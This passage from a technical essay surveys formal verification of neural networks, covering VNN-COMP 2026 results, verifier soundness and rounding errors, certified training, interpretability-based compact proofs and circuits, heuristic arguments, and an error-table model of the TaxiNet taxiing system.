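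Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, which allows 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) combinations of active and inactive ReLUs. Checking them all is the worst case, but tools now prove or disprove the ACAS Xu properties in seconds because good bounds eliminate almost all the combinations. A network's size alone doesn't predict how well the bounds will work. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that for large networks, developers usually give up completeness and accept a sound tool that sometimes returns "unknown".

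Memory is another limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give the example of a layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 units, whose weights alone fill about 4 gigabytes. Splitting the calculation across two GPUs reduced peak memory on each from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. In branch and bound, however, they found that the adjustable slopes used more memory than the weights, so splitting the weights alone gives only part of the saving.

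### What verifiers settled in 2026

Tool developers have compared their programs since 2020 in the annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and 11 teams entered 13 tools in 2026.

Each instance in the competition consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool receives 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and none if it runs out of time or stops without an answer. It loses 150 points for a wrong answer. A benchmark is a set of related instances, and it enters the main track if at least half of the entrants vote for it. The organisers run all the tools on rented machines of equal cost and scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark receives 100.

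The winner was α,β-CROWN, which has won every year since 2021 and comes from a team led by the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. Ladner and colleagues report that it scored 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points and settled 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The table shows its results on some of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Instances | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsettled |
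|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Power grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | 69 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

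The 94% figure would not apply to networks in general. Nearly a third of the instances concern two small sentence classifiers, and the winning team proposed or helped propose seven of the 24 benchmarks in the main track. However, the proposers of several benchmarks had removed the easiest instances beforehand.

Progress since 2017 is clearest for ACAS Xu. The organisers check properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and properties 5 to 10 on one network each, for a total of 186 instances, each with a 116-second limit. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 instances, and α,β-CROWN took about two seconds for many of the proofs. A separate benchmark contained 50 monotonicity properties of ACAS Xu networks, written in VNN-LIB 2.0. All 50 are false, and four tools found a counterexample to every one.

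In the power grid benchmark, a network proposes settings for generators. A second part attached to the network calculates how far these settings violate the grid's physical limits, such as line capacity. The 62 proofs show that the violation stays within a chosen tolerance for every demand in a given range.

Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, are harder to verify because they multiply values derived from the input by one another and use curved functions that two straight lines fit poorly. The proposers therefore cut the competition's two vision transformers down to two and three layers. These networks correctly classify 60% and 62% of ordinary test images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. The property to prove is that changing each pixel by up to 1/255, one brightness step in a typical image file, does not alter the network's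 answer. The proposers first excluded images for which an attack program found a counterexample or a basic method found a proof. α,β-CROWN then proved the property for 123 of 200 images within 100 seconds each.

VGG-16 is a full-sized image classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 input numbers. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 benchmark instances, and the next three tools proved 16, 15 and 15. The permitted changes range from a single pixel to every pixel, but the benchmark's description does not state how much each pixel may change. The result shows that the tools can process a network of this size, but without that figure, readers can infer little about how robust the network is.

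The traffic sign networks have about a hundredth as many parameters, but no tool proved any instance for them. Most of their weights can only be +1 or −1, which saves energy in a vehicle. The most accurate of the three recognises 96% of the German signs in its test set, yet α,β-CROWN found alterations that cause misclassification in 36 of the 45 instances.

Even successful proofs sometimes cover only tiny changes to the input. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of 100 instances in the MetaRoom benchmark, which concerns movements of a robot's camera rather than noise in its pixels. Typical movements are a shift of 0.01 millimetres and a turn of 0.00025 degrees.

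Vibecheck placed second in both tracks. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University produced it in two months with Claude Code, a tool in which a language model writes the program. It combines established techniques, including linear bounds, zonotopes, and branch and bound. In the main track, it settled 3,108 instances, 56 fewer than the winner, and received no penalty for a wrong answer. This is evidence that Vibecheck is reliable, but it comes from testing, and verifiers are supposed to provide stronger evidence than testing does.

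### Wrong answers from verifiers

Soundness is a mathematical property of an algorithm, but the program that implements it may have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools received penalties in the main track. Agate had 955, which its developer attributes partly to a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14, ACT 10 and SobolBox 2, while CORA and α,β-CROWN had one each. The organisers count false answers together with missing or invalid counterexamples, so the number of false proofs cannot be determined from these figures.

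For most instances, nobody knows the right answer in advance. When tools disagree, the organisers run the proposed counterexample through the network, and if it violates the property, every tool that reported a proof loses points. A false proof therefore goes unnoticed unless a competitor finds a counterexample. ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer instances, 77 more than the winner, and received full marks. The benchmark's proposers removed most images with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore not expose unsound tools. ACT's 200 proofs may be correct, but the competition provides little evidence either way.

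SobolBox, another example, estimates the range of outputs by sampling, and its developer describes the resulting "holds" answers as "high-confidence but unsound". It gave 115 such answers on ACAS Xu without a penalty, so the scores don't show whether an answer was proved or was a good guess that nobody has refuted.

Two benchmarks address this directly. One consists of 100 logic puzzles translated into networks, 50 with a solution and 50 without, so the organisers know every answer. The other, SoundnessBench, includes counterexamples that its designers planted where standard attack programs rarely search. α,β-CROWN received its only penalty on SoundnessBench, which its own team had proposed.

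### Training a network so that proofs succeed

Developers can make a network easier to verify by changing how they train it. Ordinary training reduces the network's error on each training image. Certified training also computes bounds on the network's outputs over a range of inputs around each image and reduces the worst error those bounds allow. This tends to produce weights for which the bounds are tight.

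The 2026 competition included six networks trained in this way. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on each network with 10,000 test images and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share for which the verifier also proved that no permitted change to the image alters the network's answer.

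| Images | Permitted change per pixel | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | Normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
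| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Ordinary training achieves well over 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10. To obtain proofs against changes of 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range, the developers gave up more than 30 percentage points of accuracy, and the proofs cover only about a third of the images. A railway would have to decide whether the proofs justify the lost accuracy, because a train detector with proven resistance to faint noise could miss more trains on a clear day than one without proofs.

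Certified accuracy also depends on the verifier. At 2/255, the wide network classifies more images correctly than the normal one but has 576 fewer certified images. The verifier also times out on 775 more images, so the wide network may be just as robust but take too long to verify. Kaulen calls verification time a major bottleneck for this line of research. The competition used 60 instances from these six networks. In Kaulen's run, α,β-CROWN had settled 42 of them within 1,000 seconds and timed out on the other 18. In the competition, it settled 38 of the 60.

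### Rounded arithmetic and checked proofs

A proof that assumes exact arithmetic may not hold for the program that runs, because the program rounds its results. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, 100,000,000 + 1 gives 100,000,000, and subtracting 100,000,000 then leaves 0. Subtracting before adding the 1 gives 1. GPUs often reorder additions to save time, so the same network can produce slightly different outputs on two machines. These differences are most likely to invalidate proofs with a narrow margin.

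Jia and Rinard (2020) exploited rounding errors to refute robustness claims, according to *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026). Some tools guard against this. PyRAT, which came third in VNN-COMP 2026, includes rounding errors in its bounds when it runs on an ordinary processor. The competition's organisers also tightened their rules, so a counterexample can now overturn another tool's proof only if it violates the property with no tolerance when they run it in one fixed software setup. If the outputs fall short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample keeps its points, but the proof also stands. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that their reference setup rounds too, so borderline cases have no answer that holds on every machine.

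George and colleagues describe other ways the verified network can differ from the deployed one. Developers usually write a network in one program and export it to another format for the verifier, and the export can change its behaviour. For example, some networks add a border of zeros around an image before processing it. If the exported version repeats the edge pixels instead, the verifier will produce a valid proof about the wrong network.

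With TorchLean, the developer defines the network once, in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant whose small core program checks every step of a proof. The same definition can then run as a program, serve as a formula over exact or rounded numbers, or produce bounds, so these uses no longer depend on separate copies.

An outside tool can still search for the proof, as long as it supplies a certificate that Lean can check. For the property y ≤ 2.5, a certificate could list the three cases and a linear bound for each. The checker would only need to confirm that the cases cover all permitted inputs and that the inequalities hold. This would remove much of the need to trust α,β-CROWN, or a verifier written by a language model. However, difficult instances may need very long certificates, and Lean does not verify TorchLean's fast GPU routines. Ladner and colleagues name certificates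 for every proof as a long-term goal of the competition.

### Language models

Words, unlike pixels, cannot change by small amounts. Trying every possible sequence is also impossible, since a vocabulary of 32,000 word pieces allows about 10⁹⁰ sequences of length 20. Verifiers therefore usually work with embeddings, the lists of numbers that language models convert text into.

VNN-COMP, for example, includes two sentence classifiers, one that decides whether a user is asking a chatbot if it is human and one that screens medical questions. A separate, larger language model first converts each sentence and many rewordings of it into lists of 30 numbers. The property is that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the smallest box containing all these lists. It held for 418 of the 1,080 boxes. Some of the 662 counterexamples may not correspond to any sentence, because a box also contains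 points that no text produces. A proof covers only rewordings whose lists fall inside the box, and it does not verify the language model's conversion.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a related method to the whole of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. The property is that the model's choice of next word piece, out of 50,257, stays the same for all embeddings within a small distance of the original. The method multiplies its estimated error by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, it certified 54% of cases at a distance of 0.002, but tests contradicted some of its certificates. With a factor of 2, 450 checks on GPT-2 and a smaller model found no contradictions, but the share of cases certified fell to 40%. Because the choice of safety factor relies on testing, the certificates are weaker than the proofs for ACAS Xu.

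The NeuralSAT team has also worked on these models. Its paper *ZonoGPT* (Duong, Le and Nguyen, 2026), listed by Ladner and colleagues, works towards an "abstract domain" for large GPT models, which is a family of shapes, such as intervals or zonotopes, that a verifier uses to enclose sets of values. Better shapes could give tighter bounds for transformers, but the user would still need a property worth proving, and nobody has written "gives no dangerous advice" as a condition on embeddings and word pieces.

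### What a proof covers

Each of the 139 ACAS Xu proofs covers every combination of real-numbered inputs in its range, which no amount of testing could do. Sifakis's view that engineers can only test neural networks is therefore too strong. His doubts remain reasonable for very large networks, and for requirements about pedestrians or trains that nobody can define in terms of pixels.

A claim that a network is verified is incomplete unless it names the property and the permitted inputs. The ACAS Xu networks satisfy the property being checked in 139 instances and violate it in 47, and none of these properties refers to a collision. Engineers can prove more about a controller by adding a model of the machine it steers, but the result then also depends on that model.

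Suppose the railway has a proof that, for each of 1,000 photographs, its train detector's answer stays the same when no pixel changes by more than 1/255. Its engineers can then rule out noise that faint as a cause of changed answers on those photographs, if the verifier worked correctly and the deployed program matches the verified one. They must still check that the 1,000 answers are right. They can't use the proof to estimate how many trains the detector will miss in fog, because fog changes pixels by far more than 1/255.

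## Whether knowledge of network internals can supply a model

Verification tools treat a network as arithmetic, without accounting for the purpose of that arithmetic. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a field of machine learning, try to work out which algorithm a trained network has learned by studying its weights and internal values. If researchers could do this reliably, engineers would have the abstract model that a learned component lacks, written in terms they could use in a requirement.

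Sifakis puts the failure rate needed for safety-critical tasks at about one in 100 million hours, which he says AI components cannot currently achieve. He objects to them partly because they are opaque. Interpretability may reduce that opacity, but this would not necessarily make the components' properties provable, because a person can understand roughly how a network works and still be unable to state anything exact about it.

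### What an explanation has to contain

Suppose a network sets a car's braking from the distance d to an obstacle and the speed v. A researcher studies the weights and reports that the network calculates the deceleration needed to stop in time and adds a margin of 1 metre per second squared:

g(d, v) = v²/(2d) + 1.

This explanation has named variables, distance and speed, and a rule that links them to the output. To serve as a system model, it also needs a bound on the difference between g and the exact network function f. If the researcher proves that

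|f(d, v) − g(d, v)| ≤ 0.5 for every permitted d and v,

then the network always brakes at v²/(2d) + 0.5 or more. Ignoring reaction time, the car stops before the obstacle. Engineers can now put g in place of the network in the claim E, M ⊨ P, as long as they allow for an error of 0.5 in either direction.

With a bound of 2 instead of 0.5, the network might brake up to 1 metre per second squared too weakly, so the explanation would no longer prove that the car stops. It could still be a good description of how the network works. An average error of 0.5 on test cases would not be enough either, because a few cases could still have a much larger error.

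The complete record of a network's calculation for one input x explains its output without error. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls this record the "straightforward explanation". It is a formal proof that f(x) = y, but it is long, covers a single input and has no variables that a person would recognise. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) associates good explanations with compression, meaning that they use regularities to describe many observations briefly. The braking formula does this for every distance and speed, but it has an error that somebody has to bound.

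### Testing whether a network implements an algorithm

Two networks can give the same outputs but compute them differently. Causal abstraction is a framework for testing claims about how a network computes its outputs. The researcher specifies an algorithm and a map from the network's internal values to the algorithm's variables. The network implements the algorithm under that map if changing an internal value always has the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding variable.

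For example, a network might count the trains on three tracks, where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the numbers on each track:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₃)

y = h₁ + h₂

A researcher claims that the network first calculates the subtotal S = x₁ + x₂ and then adds x₃, and that h₁ represents S. To test this, she runs the network on the counts (1, 0, 1), where it outputs 2, and on (2, 1, 0), where h₁ is 3. She then repeats the first run but replaces h₁ with the 3 from the second. If her claim is right, the output should be 3 + 1 = 4, and the network outputs 4.

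Suppose another network calculates h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₃) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂). It gives the same total as the previous network for every input. In the second run its h₁ is 2, and copying this value into the first run gives 2 + 0 = 2. If h₁ represented S, the answer would have been 4, so the claim is false for this network.

With counts from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 inputs and a million pairs, so a computer can try every swap. Nobody can do this for photographs, so researchers try a sample of swaps. Passing such a test is evidence that the algorithm describes the network, but it doesn't supply the bound that the braking example needed.

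### Maps that do the work themselves

The result of the test also depends on which maps the researcher may use. Suppose a third network packs the three counts into one number,

h = x₁ + 10x₂ + 100x₃,

and its later layers turn h into the total. For the counts (1, 0, 1), h is 101. One researcher claims that the network first calculates x₁ + x₂, and her map reads this subtotal by adding the last two digits of h. To set the subtotal to 3, she changes h to 103. The network outputs 4, as her algorithm predicts. A colleague claims that the network first calculates x₂ + x₃, and his map adds the first two digits. He sets his subtotal to 3 by changing h to 301, and the network again outputs 4, as his algorithm predicts.

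Both claims pass for every input, although the network may calculate neither subtotal, because the maps do the addition. If the map is unrestricted, almost any network can be matched to almost any algorithm, a problem that became known in 2025 as the non-linear representation dilemma.

Researchers can respond by allowing only simple maps, such as weighted sums of internal values. No weighted sum of h alone gives x₁ + x₂, so both claims would then fail. But a network may really store a variable in a more complicated form, which a researcher using only weighted sums would miss. Choosing which maps to allow therefore requires an assumption about how networks store information.

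The dilemma is less serious if the purpose of the explanation is to prove something. A proof has to include the map's computation, so a map that recovers the inputs and runs the algorithm itself makes the proof no shorter. This suggests judging an explanation by how much it shortens a proof.

### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on very small transformers. Each network reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. The researchers trained 151 networks from different random starting weights, then set out to prove a lower bound on each network's accuracy over all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible sequences.

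Close study of one network revealed a simple algorithm. A transformer combines the items in its input by giving each a share of "attention". In this network, each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, so a 20 gets nearly 20,000 times as much as a 12. The network then copies whatever it attends to. An item's place in the sequence hardly matters, and neither does the direct path, a connection that bypasses the attention step. Summary statistics for the other 150 networks fitted the same description.

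The simplest proof is to run the network on every sequence, which requires no knowledge of its internals. A shorter proof uses the way the network's parts fit together. In the sequence 7, 20, 3, 12, the largest number is 20, and the last, which has a special role in the calculation, is 12. Gross and colleagues proved that if the network answers correctly for the sequences made from 20, 12 and at most one of the other two numbers, it also answers correctly for the original. The proof therefore only has to cover combinations of three numbers, of which there are at most 64³, or about 262,000.

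Even shorter proofs use the algorithm itself to avoid checking every combination of three. Since small numbers get little attention, the proof can group all numbers well below the largest and assume that the most harmful of them is present. The table gives the average accuracy proved for the 151 networks and the approximate number of arithmetic operations.

| Method of proof | Operations | Accuracy proved |
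|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Examine three numbers at a time | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Examine two numbers at a time | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a technique for combining varying terms | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Simplify the direct path and bound the rest with a standard matrix method | 2 million | 0.0003% |

The first step reduces the computation by a factor of about four million and lowers the proven accuracy by less than five percentage points. The next step reduces the computation by only a factor of 16 and lowers the proven accuracy by 25 points. The networks are the same throughout, and their true average accuracy is 99.92%. A proven accuracy of 70.2% means that the method cannot rule out errors on the remaining sequences, even though the networks make hardly any.

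These proofs cover the entire input space, whereas a robustness proof covers the neighbourhood of one image. As a measure of understanding, Gross and colleagues counted the values each proof had to look up because the explanation did not account for them. Shorter proofs tended to have fewer such values. Among proofs of equal length, the bound tended to be tighter when the explanation matched the network more closely. They call the evidence for both relationships suggestive. They could not shorten the part of the proof that deals with copying, and the proofs revealed nothing surprising about the networks.

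A computer can run all 16.8 million four-number sequences, so measuring the accuracy of these networks doesn't require an explanation of how they work. An explanation could help with longer inputs. There are about 10¹⁸ sequences of ten numbers, but the computation in the three-number proof grows only with the square of the sequence length.

### Why small leftovers become large

The explanation accounts for nearly all of the attention calculation. The network multiplies four matrices to score each pair of numbers in the sequence. The strongest pattern in the results gives larger numbers higher scores, and it is about 620 times as strong as the next. After Gross and colleagues removed this pattern and several weaker ones, the remainder looked like noise.

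In the network the researchers examined most closely, no two entries in the same row of the remainder differed by more than 1.85. On the same scale, the score rises by about 7 on average when a number increases by one, so the remainder is too small to have much effect. But the researchers obtained 1.85 by multiplying the four matrices, the calculation that a shorter proof is meant to avoid. They compared several ways of bounding the difference between entries in a row.

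| Method | Bound on the difference |
|---|---|
| Actual value | 1.85 |
| Row differences, after removing the two strongest patterns from each matrix | 5.67 |
| Largest stretching factor of the product | 10.7 |
| Largest stretching factors of the four matrices, multiplied together | 43 |
| Row differences, applied to one matrix after another | 97 |
| Overall sizes of the four matrices, multiplied together | 2,732 |

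With a bound of 97, the proof must allow for the possibility that the remainder outweighs a gap of about 14 between two numbers' scores. Proofs that used this method and a simplified direct path certified an average accuracy of 28%. A bound of 2,732 is several times the whole range of scores for the numbers 0 to 63, so it gives no information about which number receives the most attention.

The bounds grow because a proof must assume, at each multiplication, that the leftovers in one matrix line up with those in the next in the most damaging way. Real leftovers point in unrelated directions and mostly cancel, but a worst-case proof cannot rely on this without showing why they cannot line up. Multiplying everything out would show this, but it would require the full computation. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, human-readable explanation of why the leftovers cannot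 line up.

These networks have a single layer. In a deeper network, the leftovers from each layer pass through every later layer, so the problem is likely to get worse. The interval bounds that Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured similarly loosened with depth.

### Opening the last black box in a small network

The transformers that find a maximum lack the layer of ReLU-like units that most language models have between attention steps. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to networks that have such a layer. These networks add two numbers modulo 59, as on a clock with 59 positions, so 40 + 30 gives 11. This task is a standard test case in interpretability. Earlier researchers had described what goes into the ReLU layer and what comes out, but had checked what happens in between by running every input.

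The networks represent each number by waves, as positions around the clock. The ReLU layer has to convert a wave for half the sum of the inputs into one for the whole sum. Yip and colleagues found that it does this by approximating the area under a curve with rectangles. Each of the 512 ReLUs supplies one rectangle, and the exact area is the wave the network needs.

They could then bound the layer's error without trying all 3,481 pairs of inputs. The curve is never steeper than 2, so the height of a rectangle is wrong by at most twice the horizontal distance from the point where the network evaluates the curve. Adding these maximum errors for all the rectangles takes a number of steps proportional to the number of ReLUs. For the four waves in the main network, the proved bounds were 48% to 70% of the average size of the quantity the layer computes, while the actual errors were 3% to 5%.

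A bound below 100% shows that the explanation accounts for some of what the layer does, since a layer that output nothing would have an error of 100%. It falls well short of proving that the network adds correctly. The bound is loose partly because, once again, it adds up errors that mostly cancel in practice. A rectangle that is too high often stands beside one that is too low, but Yip and colleagues don't know how to calculate the resulting cancellation efficiently.

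The same paper shows that an explanation can appear complete but omit an important detail. An earlier formula for such networks predicted weak scores for the right answer on certain pairs of inputs. In the main network, this formula accounted for 86% of the variation in the scores, while a simpler one accounted for 98%. Yip and colleagues traced the difference to a faint second wave in most ReLUs, which strengthens the right answer for just those pairs. An engineer who had used the earlier formula as a system model would have expected a weakness that the network did not have, and a missing detail could also hide a real failure.

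An explanation that holds for one set of weights may also not hold for another. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks that differed only in their random seeds, and each learned to add every pair correctly. In 100 of them, every ReLU used the same main wave for its input and its output, as the explanation requires. In another 27, fewer than ten ReLUs departed from this pattern. The researchers calculated error bounds only for the 100, which had 358 main waves in total. The actual errors were below 10% for 295 of these waves, and half of those 295 waves had a proved bound of 40% or less. An engineer who retrained a network would therefore have to check the explanation again, even if the new network performed just as well.

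### Circuits with proved error bounds

A circuit is a part of a network that researchers believe is responsible for some behaviour. To test this, they fix everything outside the circuit at constant values, often zero, and check whether the output stays about the same. Most methods check this for a sample of inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) used the verifier α,β-CROWN to prove that the output stays about the same for every input in a continuous range.

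They place the full network and the circuit side by side and give both the same input. The verifier then has to show that

|f_C(z) − f(z)| ≤ δ for every input z within ε of the chosen images,

where f_C is the output of the circuit. The search begins with the whole network and removes one part at a time, keeping each removal only if the verifier can still prove the bound. The parts are single neurons in the network for handwritten digits (MNIST), and filters, which are groups of units that look for the same pattern across an image, in the other three. TaxiNet uses synthetic runway images to help steer a taxiing aircraft. Each circuit covers a small group of images, usually three of the same class.

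| Images | Parts in the network | Parts in a sampled circuit | Sampled circuits within the bound | Parts in a proved circuit | Time per proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

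The sampling method took less than half a second per circuit, but most of its circuits left the permitted range somewhere near the images on which it had tested them. The permitted changes were small, from 0.001 for traffic signs to 0.015 for CIFAR-10. This is a reason to distrust circuits that researchers have checked only on examples, including those in larger networks. (The comparison leaves out between 1% and 5% of cases, in which the verifier ran out of time.)

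A second guarantee covers the values given to the parts of the network outside the circuit. Setting those parts to zero is arbitrary, since they may never all be zero in use. Hadad and colleagues therefore let them take any values they could have for inputs in a given range, and proved that the output stays within δ of the original. This took between 3 and 90 minutes per circuit. Of the circuits found using zeros or average values, between 33% and 63% passed the same check.

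The third kind of guarantee concerns size. A circuit might fail if any single part is removed, yet still work if two parts are removed together. Under certain conditions on the two ranges, the search provably ends with a circuit from which no group of parts can be removed. Even then, a different and smaller circuit may exist. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network of six parts that outputs its second input, x₂. One part copies x₂ and is enough alone. Two others are also enough together, because one copies x₁ and the other detects whether x₁ and x₂ differ. These two circuits share no parts, and each reproduces the network exactly, so a small and faithful circuit isn't necessarily the only correct explanation.

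Of the methods described here, this one comes closest to the error bound in the braking example. If a circuit's output is always at least 3 in some range, and δ is 2, then the network's output is at least 1 there. However, the bounds are loose. For TaxiNet, δ is 0.92, which equals the network's typical error. For the digits, the bound applies only to the score of the correct class, so the circuit and the network could still output different digits. Hadad and colleagues also tried a stricter version for the digits that preserves the correct class's lead over the runner-up, and the proved circuits then had 12 neurons on average.

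Proved circuits can also grow to include almost the whole network, and then they explain very little. When Hadad and colleagues increased the permitted change for the digits from 0.01 to 0.05, the average circuit grew from 15.8 to 28.8 of the 31 neurons. For TaxiNet, a change of 0.01 required 7.9 of the 8 filters.

The circuits do not yet make verification easier either. To certify one, α,β-CROWN has to analyse the original network and the circuit together. If it can do that, it can probably also prove a simple property of the original network directly. A circuit would save work only if engineers could reuse it for many properties or inputs, but each of these circuits covers about three images. The circuits also consist of numbered neurons and filters, so someone still has to find out what these represent.

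### Larger language models

Research on large language models has concentrated on finding variables that people can name. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that rewrites the values in a layer as a short list of active "features" from a large set. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. Yip and colleagues cite Marks et al. (2024) and Engels et al. (2024) as evidence that such features do not fully capture the structure of the most capable models, and argue that features alone are not enough for worst-case guarantees. Much of a layer's behaviour remains unexplained without an account of how the layer turns input features into output features.

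Circuit tracing, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, is an attempt to supply the missing rules. It replaces parts of the model with a substitute that is easier to interpret and follows how features influence one another on a particular prompt. A researcher can then change a feature and check whether the output changes as predicted, much as in the train-counting test, but this checks a prediction about only one prompt. A proof about a set of prompts would need a bound on the difference between the substitute and the model that holds for every prompt in the set, which the trace does not provide.

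Other researchers train networks in which most of the weights are zero. Each unit then has few connections, so there is less to explain. This could help with the unexplained parts of a network that undermine compact proofs, because a connection with zero weight contributes no error. But researchers still have to bound the effect of every nonzero connection outside the circuit, and the training doesn't provide that bound.

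### Whether a proof needs understanding

The ACAS Xu proofs showed that verification doesn't require interpretability, at least for small networks and for properties of a few measured inputs. Even in the experiment on finding a maximum, the tightest bound came from running the network on every sequence, which requires no understanding of its internals.

The argument for using knowledge of a network's internals is that it could shorten proofs about the network's behavior. Checking every input becomes impossible as the number of inputs grows, and general-purpose bounds become too loose in large networks. A proof about the whole input space of a large network would therefore have to use some regularity in its weights, which is what interpretability researchers look for. The evidence for this argument comes from networks that do elementary arithmetic.

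Even if proofs need regularities, people may not need to find or understand them. A program could search for compact proofs and check them mechanically. Gross and colleagues point out that such a search would find only as much structure as the proof needs. They noticed, for example, that attention scores rise almost linearly as the numbers grow. A proof of the length they were considering did not require that fact, so an automated search could have succeeded without reporting it. Engineers could then have a valid proof but no model that they could read, use in a larger design or show to a regulator.

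Understanding the network would also leave part of the specification problem unsolved. Gross and colleagues could prove a bound on accuracy because "the largest of four numbers" has an exact definition. If a variable inside a train detector seemed to represent trains, a proof about that variable would guarantee nothing when the variable missed a real train, which is the same weakness the octagon detector has.

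### Heuristic arguments in place of proof

Gross and colleagues suggest getting around the leftovers by giving up worst-case proof and estimating what typically happens. The idea comes from *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, a 2022 paper by Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu. The Alignment Research Center, which funded the work on compact proofs, has pursued such "heuristic arguments" as a substitute for proofs that may be too long to find.

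A heuristic argument treats quantities as unrelated until someone finds a reason to think otherwise. Suppose 100 leftover terms each add or subtract 1 from a score. A worst-case proof must allow for a total error of 100, in case all the signs agree. If the signs are independent, the total usually stays within 20. For the remainder in the attention scores, this kind of reasoning could justify a figure much closer to 1.85 than to 97, without multiplying out the matrices.

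The result is an estimate that later information can overturn. If someone discovers that 50 of the signs always agree, the estimate has to change, whereas a correct proof stays correct. The estimate can be useful without being sound, like the GPT-2 certificates with their safety factor.

Heuristic estimates would be most valuable for failures too rare to measure. Nobody can test a component long enough to observe a failure that happens once in 100 million hours, but calculating an estimate from the weights would not require observing one. Assuming independence is also most dangerous for such rare failures. If a train detector misses one frame in a thousand and the misses are independent, it will miss three frames in a row once in a billion times. But fog may cause it to miss all three, which would make this failure more common than the calculation suggests.

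## Replacing a perception network with a measured model of its errors

Engineers can also measure how often a perception network gives wrong answers, without analyzing its internals. They then use a small table of these error rates in place of the camera and network in a model of the whole vehicle. The safety requirement refers to positions and angles, so nobody has to define a runway in pixels. However, any conclusion about safety depends on the images used to measure the error rates.

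Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, applied this method to TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. They used PRISM, a model checker that computes the probability of a failure as well as whether one is possible. (Another approach keeps the network and replaces only the camera, with a program that generates images.)

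### From images to a table

TaxiNet has 24 layers and takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels. It estimates the cross-track error, which is the aircraft's distance in metres from the centre line, and the heading error, which is the angle in degrees between the aircraft's direction and the line. A controller uses both estimates to steer the aircraft, which must stay within 8 metres of the line and must not turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

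This kind of model checker needs a finite number of states, so Păsăreanu and colleagues divided the 16-metre width into five 3.2-metre bands, and the headings into left, straight (within about 12 degrees of the line) and right. They then ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images labelled with the aircraft's true position and heading, and counted its outputs. The counts for heading were as follows.

| True heading | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right | Total |
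|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 | 7,035 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 | 2,101 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 | 1,972 |

Such a table is called a confusion matrix. Dividing each count by its row total gives a probability. TaxiNet classifies a straight heading correctly with probability 4,748/7,035 = 0.675 and as a left heading with probability 2,139/7,035 = 0.304. A second matrix covers position. TaxiNet places the aircraft in the centre band in 152 of the 398 images taken from the far-left band.

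The size of these matrices depends on the number of bands and headings, so the method would work equally well for a network a thousand times larger. It also doesn't require access to the network's weights.

### The chain of states

The controller goes straight if the estimates indicate that the aircraft is in the centre band with a straight heading, or is already heading back towards the line. Otherwise it steers back towards the line. In the aircraft model, turning right from a straight heading moves the aircraft one band to the right and leaves it pointing right. From there, going straight moves it another band to the right, turning left straightens it, and turning right again takes it past 35 degrees.

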